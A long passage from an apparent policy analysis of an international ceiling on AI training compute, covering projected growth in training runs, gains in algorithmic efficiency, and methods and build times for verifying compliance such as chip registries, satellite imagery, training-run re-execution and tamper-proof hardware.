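A longer run raises the first factor but lowers the second, because the run had to start earlier with worse technology. The product is largest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years or 8.6 months. Epoch AI also gets 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best run length.

To project the growth in run length, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the logarithm of training time for 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest when it appeared. The trend reaches the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Astra may already be close to the limit, since according to *GPT 6*, OpenAI was still doing reinforcement learning at the end of August 2026, about eight months after the run began.

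If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of growth since 2018 to run length, about a third. Removing that third on a logarithmic scale would leave about 2.9-fold growth. Developers could make up the loss by using more chips, either building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites.

#### Longer waits for each tenfold increase

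In a second study, Epoch AI examined how long it takes to go from planning a project to deploying the model. It found that renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one or two years, and a site with its own power plant, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two or three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four or five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

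Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They pay for one step, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide about the next. As each step takes longer, investors wait longer for evidence that would justify more spending. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of computing hardware in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

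Doubling the wait this way cuts average growth from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year. The same doubling would cut growth in training runs from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year. But the study covers a company's whole stock of chips, and a developer can keep enlarging its biggest run for a while by giving it a larger share of them. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years, until 2026 or 2027.

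The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is also rough. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and a government that wanted to move quickly could fund much larger increases. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, but does not expect developers to avoid a slowdown altogether.

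#### Chips, power and spending in 2026

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Individual developers can outgrow the market only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their capacity grew fourfold a year while the world's kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in a little over three years and could not keep up the fourfold growth after that.

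Single sites are growing faster than chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. But Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with a return to the trend soon after, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Electricity could also become a constraint. Bhatia writes that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year, and that researchers expect it to be comparable to New York's current consumption by 2030.

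Spending on compute has not slowed yet. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year, Anthropic would get 5.4 times as much computing power each year and OpenAI 4.1 times. Both rates are close to the old trend, although much of the computing power goes to serving customers. OpenAI's next training run may also be much larger. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, and a run as long as Astra's on four times as many chips would use about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

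### The table under slower growth

Three slower growth rates cover most of these possibilities. The largest run's compute would grow 3.6-fold a year if runs stopped getting longer but the rest of the trend continued, 2.5-fold if it grew only as fast as world chip sales, and 1.7-fold if the pace from Grok 4 to Astra continued. The last rate is also close to what Epoch AI's central projection implies after 2030, when Epoch expects shortages of power and chips to hold investment growth to 20 per cent a year. The table again starts from Astra in September 2026.

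| Ceiling | Growth 3.6× a year | Growth 2.5× a year | Growth 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10^28 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 10^29 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 8.9 |

Slower growth does not delay reaching a ceiling at 10^27. For a ceiling at 10^28, it moves the date from early 2028 to the summer of 2028, the spring of 2029 or early 2031, depending on how much growth slows. The first two dates are more likely than the last, given the hardware that OpenAI has announced and the rate at which companies are still increasing their spending. Errors in estimating the largest run also shift the date more when growth is slow. An error of a factor of three shifts it by 1.2 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and by 2.1 years at 1.7-fold.

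Negotiators could use the formula in reverse to find the ceiling that gives them the time they need, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate they assume. For five years of room from September 2026, the ceiling would have to be 2.8 × 10^30 FLOP if runs grew fivefold a year, but 8.8 × 10^28 if they grew 2.5-fold. If negotiators chose the higher figure and growth then slowed to 2.5-fold, runs would not reach the ceiling for almost nine years. If they chose the lower one and growth stayed at fivefold, runs would reach it in less than three years.

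### What extrapolation cannot show

The data cover only publicly known runs. Epoch AI notes that developers release models some time after training them and never announce some at all, though it thinks the largest usually become known. In the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a commenter guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, had 10 to 25 times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, or 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The commenter suspects that reinforcement learning took a similar amount. If the upper figures are right, a developer had reached 10^27 FLOP in 2025, well before Astra. This is one person's guess, but nothing the companies have published rules it out.

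The trend also depends on which compute people count. Epoch AI's figures cover a model's final training run. If half of Astra's compute went to reinforcement learning, a rule that counted only pre-training would put the model at 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP and leave five more months of headroom at fivefold growth a year. Aguirre's broader rule would raise the total, and Epoch AI leaves open whether to count that way.

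The count of years leaves out compute spent on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, while the final run of Grok 4 cost around $500 million. OpenAI's total development compute probably rose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 even though the final run shrank, which left the company's best model further below any ceiling. The count therefore measures how long companies can keep enlarging their biggest run, and a company can make a good deal of progress without doing so.

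Finally, every growth rate here comes from years in which no government had banned large runs, and a ceiling could change the rate. Investors commit money to the biggest sites two or three years before anyone uses them, so a ban due to take effect in 2028 would affect decisions made now. If investors held back, runs might level off well below the limit. The ceiling might then look symbolic, although it had changed what companies built. Developers might instead hurry to finish their largest runs before the ban took effect, or build the same data centres anyway, since they can use the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

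## Measurements of how far capability can rise under a fixed compute limit

A ceiling fixes the number of FLOP in a training run but not how much capability a developer gets from them. Better methods raise effective compute even when training compute stays the same. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, then after t years a ceiling allows

effective compute = ceiling × g^t

If training methods become g times more efficient each year, a fixed compute ceiling will permit a model that needs ten times as much compute with today's methods after ln 10 / ln g years. At threefold improvement a year, that takes 2.1 years, so a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP adopted now would by early 2029 permit a model that takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The critics' claim that a ceiling takes effect too late therefore depends heavily on g, and central estimates of g range from about 1.6 to 60.

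### How fast efficiency improves

Most estimates rest on models that companies have already released. Researchers use each model's training compute, release date and test scores to work out how quickly the compute needed for a given score has fallen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, or almost threefold a year. Their method assumed that all developers had equally good techniques at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for biases like this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

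Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability thus fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. The three families gave very different values of k, so the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

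By the same calculation, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training runs stopped growing, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier, where compute grew as well. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart, so an advance of that size would take almost two years instead of one. This estimate is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the gain at fixed compute between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the frontier's pace.

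MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, it tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate of improvement was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average gave sixtyfold. These figures measure how fast the compute needed to match what someone else has already achieved falls, often through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Under a ceiling, nobody could lawfully train a model above the limit to distill from, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the best permitted model would improve. They matter more for enforcement, because they determine how soon a small hidden cluster could reproduce that model.

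Patel and Han (2026) found slower progress in the controlled experiments of *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models from scratch, combining published model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 over the period, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a 10^27 ceiling, and the experiments excluded synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

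Anson Ho weighs most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He warns that this estimate might change from one day to the next.

The table shows what these rates imply. The last two columns give the share of growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, that would be lost if training runs stopped growing. One column assumes that runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the long-term trend, and the other assumes 1.7-fold a year, the rate at which the record for the largest run has grown since Grok 4.

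| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the ceiling allows ten times the effective compute | Growth removed, if runs would have grown 5× a year | Growth removed, if 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 5.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 3× | 2.1 | 59% | 33% |
| 6× | 1.3 | 47% | 23% |
| 10× | 1.0 | 41% | 19% |
| 20× | 0.8 | 35% | 15% |

### Whether the gains need ever larger runs

The table assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after runs stopped growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. To find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, they removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most had each cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer,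 which nearly all language models now use, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total below a factor of 100.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the training compute of a notable model in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which developers adopted after 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two that depend on scale, the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, account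 for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using two inventions in ever larger training runs, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. A compute ceiling would stop that part of the progress, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

This result supports a low ceiling more than a high one. A new design whose advantage grows with scale would have a very large advantage in a run of 10^27 FLOP. If companies in 2012 had been able to train with up to 10^22 FLOP but no more, the transformer would still have given them the whole 352-fold gain once someone invented it. A high ceiling also leaves room for the large experiments that researchers need to recognise such a design, which may look unimpressive in small ones. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP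 would leave far less room for these experiments.

The evidence for scale-dependence is also limited. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the main result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The study covers methods only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which would be surprising if most gains needed larger runs. Ho thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

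Much of the research that produces new methods uses little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Peter Barnett that developers came up with about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is about 10^21 FLOP in total, a millionth of a 10^27 FLOP ceiling. Confirming that an idea works at scale takes far more compute, but a company can run as many medium-sized tests as it has chips for. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

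### Gains from post-training and from longer thinking

GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, at 2.65 against 2.09. With k at 0.168, gaining that 0.56 from compute alone would have required a run 28 times as large as GPT-4.5's. That figure is rough, because k comes from Llama models without the reasoning training that GPT-5 received.

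The years after GPT-4 come close to a natural experiment on a fixed compute limit, because most of the leading models over the next two and a half years used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 2.51 against GPT-4's 1.60. Tripling the compute would account for only about 0.18 of that 0.91-unit rise. Progress also sped up while compute grew slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

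Anthropic's figures separate gains made after pre-training from gains made during it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In the numbers reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Anthropic's own best models gained about 13.6 points a year before the spring of 2026, according to a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. At that rate, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 equals nearly fourteen months of progress.

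Post-training cannot remain a small share of training compute if developers keep enlarging it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at one per cent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Each further increase would then use up a large part of the compute allowed under a ceiling, if the rule counts post-training. A rule that counted only pre-training would not limit reinforcement learning.

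Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Reasoning models do this, which makes them much more expensive to run, but the expense is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A ceiling on training does not restrict any of this, which is a good reason for the separate speed limits that Aguirre and Miotti propose.

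### What developers achieved in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each. They include some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Each of these models therefore used less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have been more than ten times what any of them used.

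McCandlish's statement is the most direct evidence for the "too late" objection, but it covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same thread, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic built Fable 5.1 on the same pre-training run, Fable 5.1 came close to GPT-6 Astra with about a third of the compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives Astra 166 points on the capability index and Fable 5.1 164. Nesov also guesses that methods developed in 2026 have since tripled efficiency, so that repeating Fable 5.0 would now take 10^26 FLOP.

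Larger runs still seem to be worth paying for. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be allowed under a ceiling of 10^28 but not 10^27. Claude Mythos Preview, which he thinks may also have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, a level the trend would have reached five months later. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from scale.

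OpenAI's pre-training loss has also fallen, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the wider speed-up in AI research, and therefore prefers limiting perplexity to limiting compute alone.

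### AI systems that improve the algorithms

All these rates describe research done mostly by people. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8 per cent of working days, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on coding agents roughly every month. Neither figure shows how much faster training methods are improving. McCandlish expects capability to rise faster as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little.

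Automated AI research could become a runaway process if doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency, because each improvement in AI researchers would then bring the next one sooner. Some existing estimates of the returns to research are above that threshold and others are below it. Ho thinks these estimates understate recent progress, which makes a runaway more likely, but also ignore the gains that came from larger runs, which makes it less likely. On balance, he expects a shortage of compute to hold automated researchers back. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within one year of automated research, which would make a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP equivalent to one of 10^32 FLOP without that gain.

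Other obstacles may slow the process. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that millions of virtual researchers may struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of training data would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Patel and Han report a related point from Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in data are of a kind that automated researchers could find just by training on different datasets and comparing the results. Small tests like these would be legal under any high ceiling.

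### How much a ceiling would still prevent

A ceiling on training compute slows the rise in capability but does not set a maximum. How much it slows progress depends on how fast training runs would otherwise have grown. Suppose that efficiency improves threefold a year and runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. Without a ceiling, effective compute would rise 3,375-fold in three years. Once runs had reached the ceiling, the same rise would take 7.4 years, a delay of more than four years. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year and runs would have grown only 1.7-fold, the progress otherwise made in three years would take 3.7, a delay of about eight months.

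Critics who say that a ceiling would allow too much progress to matter can point to 2025 and 2026, which look more like the second case. Supporters can answer that companies are now building much larger clusters, so the coming years may look more like the first, and a ceiling would then remove the faster of two routes to more capability. However, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow only two or three years after compute stopped scaling. If dangerous capabilities are a tenfold or hundredfold gain in effective compute away, developers could reach them under a ceiling in either case, within about four years if improvement is threefold a year and within two if it is tenfold.

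The most useful new measurement would come from training models with a fixed amount of compute, say 10^25 FLOP including post-training, using the best methods of each successive year. An efficiency gain of about tenfold a year would mean that a high ceiling delays more capable models only briefly, while a gain of twofold or less would make it a serious constraint. Repeating the Gundlach experiments at larger sizes and with newer designs would show whether efficiency stops improving when training runs stop growing. It would also help to know whether reinforcement learning keeps improving models once it uses as much compute as pre-training. The companies could answer some of these questions from their own records. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss curves, and if they also published the training compute for each model on those curves, outsiders could calculate how much of the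 recent progress came from larger runs.

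## Engineering studies: what can be verified at a high ceiling, and how long it takes to build

Supporters of a high ceiling want to use the years it is in force to build a system for checking compliance. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and check what the largest sites do with them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become unworkable as the limit falls.

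### Finding and following the chips

In the simplest method, each government declares its data centres and the chips in each one. Inspectors then visit, check the identifiers of a random sample of chips against the list, and install cameras that would show anyone adding, removing or altering hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible.

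Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Officials could register each new chip at these plants and update its entry whenever someone packages, sells or moves it. If the registry works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

That search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of a proposed international slowdown called Plan A, put about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres that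 governments could declare. The 15 and 99 per cent figures may both be right, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could not compel answers. But a dishonest government could leave many chips out of its declaration.

Satellite images can reveal some undeclared sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though the chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so this equipment makes the site stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

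The figure of 10 MW rests on a single public test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about satellites. They think a search for secret data centres might work above about 50,000 chips, and would rather rely on tracking the chips.

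Electricity records give a second, independent clue, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly flat loads. Inspectors can therefore use the records to decide which buildings to look at, but not to determine which ones hold AI chips. They also need the utility company's help, and will miss any site that generates its own power.

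Koopmanschap and Barten classify Aguirre's plan as having no method for finding undeclared sites, while Miotti's includes satellites, aircraft and power monitoring. Aguirre's omission would be a serious gap under a low limit but matters less under a high one, because small hidden sites cannot do enough computing to exceed it.

### What the height of the limit changes

Consider a site just small enough to escape the satellites, with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation:

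10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP a year

At that rate, reaching 10^27 FLOP takes about eight years and reaching 10^24 takes about three days. The table gives the time for four sizes of site.

| Site | What outsiders can see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 | Time to 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s, 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 290 days | 790 years | 7,900 years |
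| 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's | 29 days | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 H100s, 100 MW | A large site, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 290 days | 8 years |

Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, a hidden site the size of a shipping container could break the rule within a year. Under a ceiling of 10^28, a site with 100,000 H100s would need eight years to break it, and one with 50,000, the size at which Scher and Thiergart think a search might work, would need sixteen. This strongly supports the claim that a high ceiling is easier to check.

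The calculation makes several assumptions that favour the inspectors, including that all the hidden chips are at one site. Ten linked sites of 10 MW would reach 10^27 in about 290 days. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but researchers are finding ways to reduce this. Scher and Thiergart consider such training one of the main difficulties for verification, and it is a reason to count chips as well as look for buildings.

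The calculation also assumes that chips stay as efficient as an H100. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in computing power per watt, or about tenfold in five years. At that rate, a 10 MW site with 2031 chips could reach 10^27 in nine months. To keep hidden sites from reaching the ceiling sooner as chips improve, negotiators would have to raise it tenfold every five years or find a way to detect smaller sites.

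Better training methods weaken the agreement more, because a hidden site then needs less compute to match what 10^27 FLOP could do when the agreement began. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the operator can wait two years and then train for less than eleven months, finishing in just under three years instead of eight. Matching what 10^28 FLOP could do takes about five years instead of 79. Governments could lower the ceiling to keep up with better methods, but hidden sites could then reach it sooner.

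A high ceiling also leaves fewer declared sites to examine closely. A site running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation needs about 790,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^28 FLOP, 79,000 to reach 10^27 and 79 to reach 10^24. If an isolated site is well below the number for the ceiling in force, inspectors need only count its chips. Only the largest clusters can reach 10^28 FLOP within a year. The 400,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly plans to bring online could do so in about 290 days if they are Blackwells.

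### Checking what the largest sites run

At these few sites, a high ceiling is harder to verify than a complete halt. Under a halt, inspectors could check that the chips were switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking a running one are not ready. Under a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP, companies would keep training, and inspectors would have to tell a lawful run of 9 × 10^27 FLOP from an unlawful one of 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, although the two look the same from outside the building.

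One way to check a developer's record of a training run is to repeat part of the run. During training, the developer records the data, settings and random numbers used, and saves copies of the model at intervals. Individual chips may also store snapshots of their own memory. Inspectors choose a short stretch of the run and repeat the training from the saved copy at its beginning, which takes only a small fraction of the original compute. If the result matches the next saved copy, the record for that stretch is probably true.

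Developers will not hand over their models for inspection unless they trust the place where inspectors work. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the record was correct. Building one is hard because each side has to believe that the other has not tampered with the chips, and staff might have to live on site with limited outside contact.

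The inspectors then add up the computing they have confirmed and compare it with the most the chips could have done. For example, a site with a million H100-equivalents can perform 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. To rule out an entirely secret run above 10^28 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 21 per cent of that capacity, compared with 99.99 per cent under a limit of 10^24. Inspectors can therefore keep much rougher accounts under a high ceiling, as long as companies stay well below it.

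The advantage shrinks as runs approach the limit. If a company declares a run of 9 × 10^27 FLOP, it could break the rule by adding just 10^27 more, so inspectors have to account for 92 per cent of the site's capacity. Ordinary engineering can make the total uncertain by more than the remaining 8 per cent. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and that a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. An agreement would have to specify which total counts.

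Inspectors also have to make sure that several declared runs are not stages of one larger run. They could require developers to start each new model from random numbers that the inspectors can reproduce, which would show that the model had not inherited earlier training.

Another method limits the wiring between chips, so inspectors would not have to see any code. Large-scale training requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while a group of about 128 can answer customers' questions with little contact with other groups. Inspectors could check that most of a site's chips sit in such groups, with only slow connections between them, and use cameras to confirm that nobody rewires them. Even at full speed, 300,000 H100-equivalents left connected for training could not reach 10^28 FLOP in a year.

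Reinforcement learning makes this method less secure, because much of the computing is a model producing answers, which small groups of chips can do well. A company could do that part of training on the chips that serve its customers. If the ceiling counts reinforcement learning, as Aguirre's rule does, checking the wiring alone will not confirm that a company has complied.

### Letting the chips report

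Hardware could do some of this verification with fewer inspectors. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, and reply times to several servers give a rough position. But if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state with physical access to them.

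A more ambitious design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations, record what is in the chip's memory, or control which other chips it communicates with. It could also enforce a licence from a regulator that allows the chip a set number of operations. The chip would stop working when these ran out, unless the owner had complied with the rules and received a new licence.

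*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes tamper-proof FLOP caps and licences of this kind a central part of its proposal, but acknowledges that the mechanisms that change hardware are not ready to deploy. A cap on each chip would not by itself limit the total compute used to train a model, since a developer could combine the allowances of many chips. The regulator would still need to know which chips had been used to train the same model.

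### Build times beside the headroom

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each mechanism would take to design and put into use. The table compares their estimates, counted from a start in September 2026, with the time left before the largest training runs reach each ceiling. If those runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach 10^28 FLOP 1.5 years after that date and 10^29 FLOP after 2.9 years.

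| Mechanism | Estimated time | Ready before runs reach 10^28? | Before 10^29? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite imagery | Under 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed records of training runs | Under 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| Joint monitoring of site entrances | Under 2 years | Perhaps | Yes |
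| Limits on connections between groups of chips | 1–2 years | Perhaps | Yes |
| Inspectors reading the code | 1–2 years | Perhaps | Yes |
| Re-running parts of declared work | 1–5 years | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Data centre trusted by both sides | 1–6 years | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Location by reply time | 2–4 years | No | Perhaps |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | No | Perhaps |
| New chips with built-in connection limits | 3–5 years | No | No |

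A ceiling of 10^27 leaves no time for any of this, since the largest runs have probably reached it. Under a ceiling of 10^28, inspectors could count chips and read code in time, but secure hardware would come too late. If runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would take 2.6 years to reach 10^28, just long enough to build location checks and FlexHEGs by the most optimistic estimates.

Inspectors can re-run only what a developer has recorded, so record-keeping has to be in place when a training run begins. The first 10^28 FLOP run could begin in the summer of 2027. Negotiations would also take up some of the time left before models reach the ceiling.

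The estimates are weak evidence. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them and call their assumptions "very optimistic". They assume that governments everywhere would respond as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also expected that a few million chips would need sensors, and thought fitting them might take many months or a couple of years. There are now 20.2 million chips, so fitting sensors to all of them would be a much bigger job, although under a high ceiling inspectors could start with the few largest sites.

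Experts disagree about whether secure hardware is possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It suggests starting with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify, because advanced on-chip mechanisms would take a few years to develop and install.

The studies omit some of the most important time estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten give no build time for any mechanism, including power monitoring, and do not say when sites below 10 MW might become detectable. They also do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and Thiergart give figures for separate mechanisms, which do not show how long a whole system would take to work reliably. They also assume political will, so they leave out the time needed to persuade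 governments to admit inspectors.

The estimates show that extra headroom would allow time to develop less intrusive inspections. Inspectors with enough access could check a ceiling using methods that exist or need a year or two of work, but they would have to see code and equipment that governments may regard as military secrets. Technologies that need a few more years would let inspectors check compliance while learning less about everything else, which rival governments might find easier to accept.

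### Whether anyone would start early

Governments have little reason to build or test a verification system for a ceiling that nobody is near. Officials who expect no violation for three years can spend this year's money on something else, and companies have no reason to let inspectors in sooner than they must. The estimated build times assume the urgency of a crisis, but part of the appeal of a distant ceiling is that it doesn't feel urgent.

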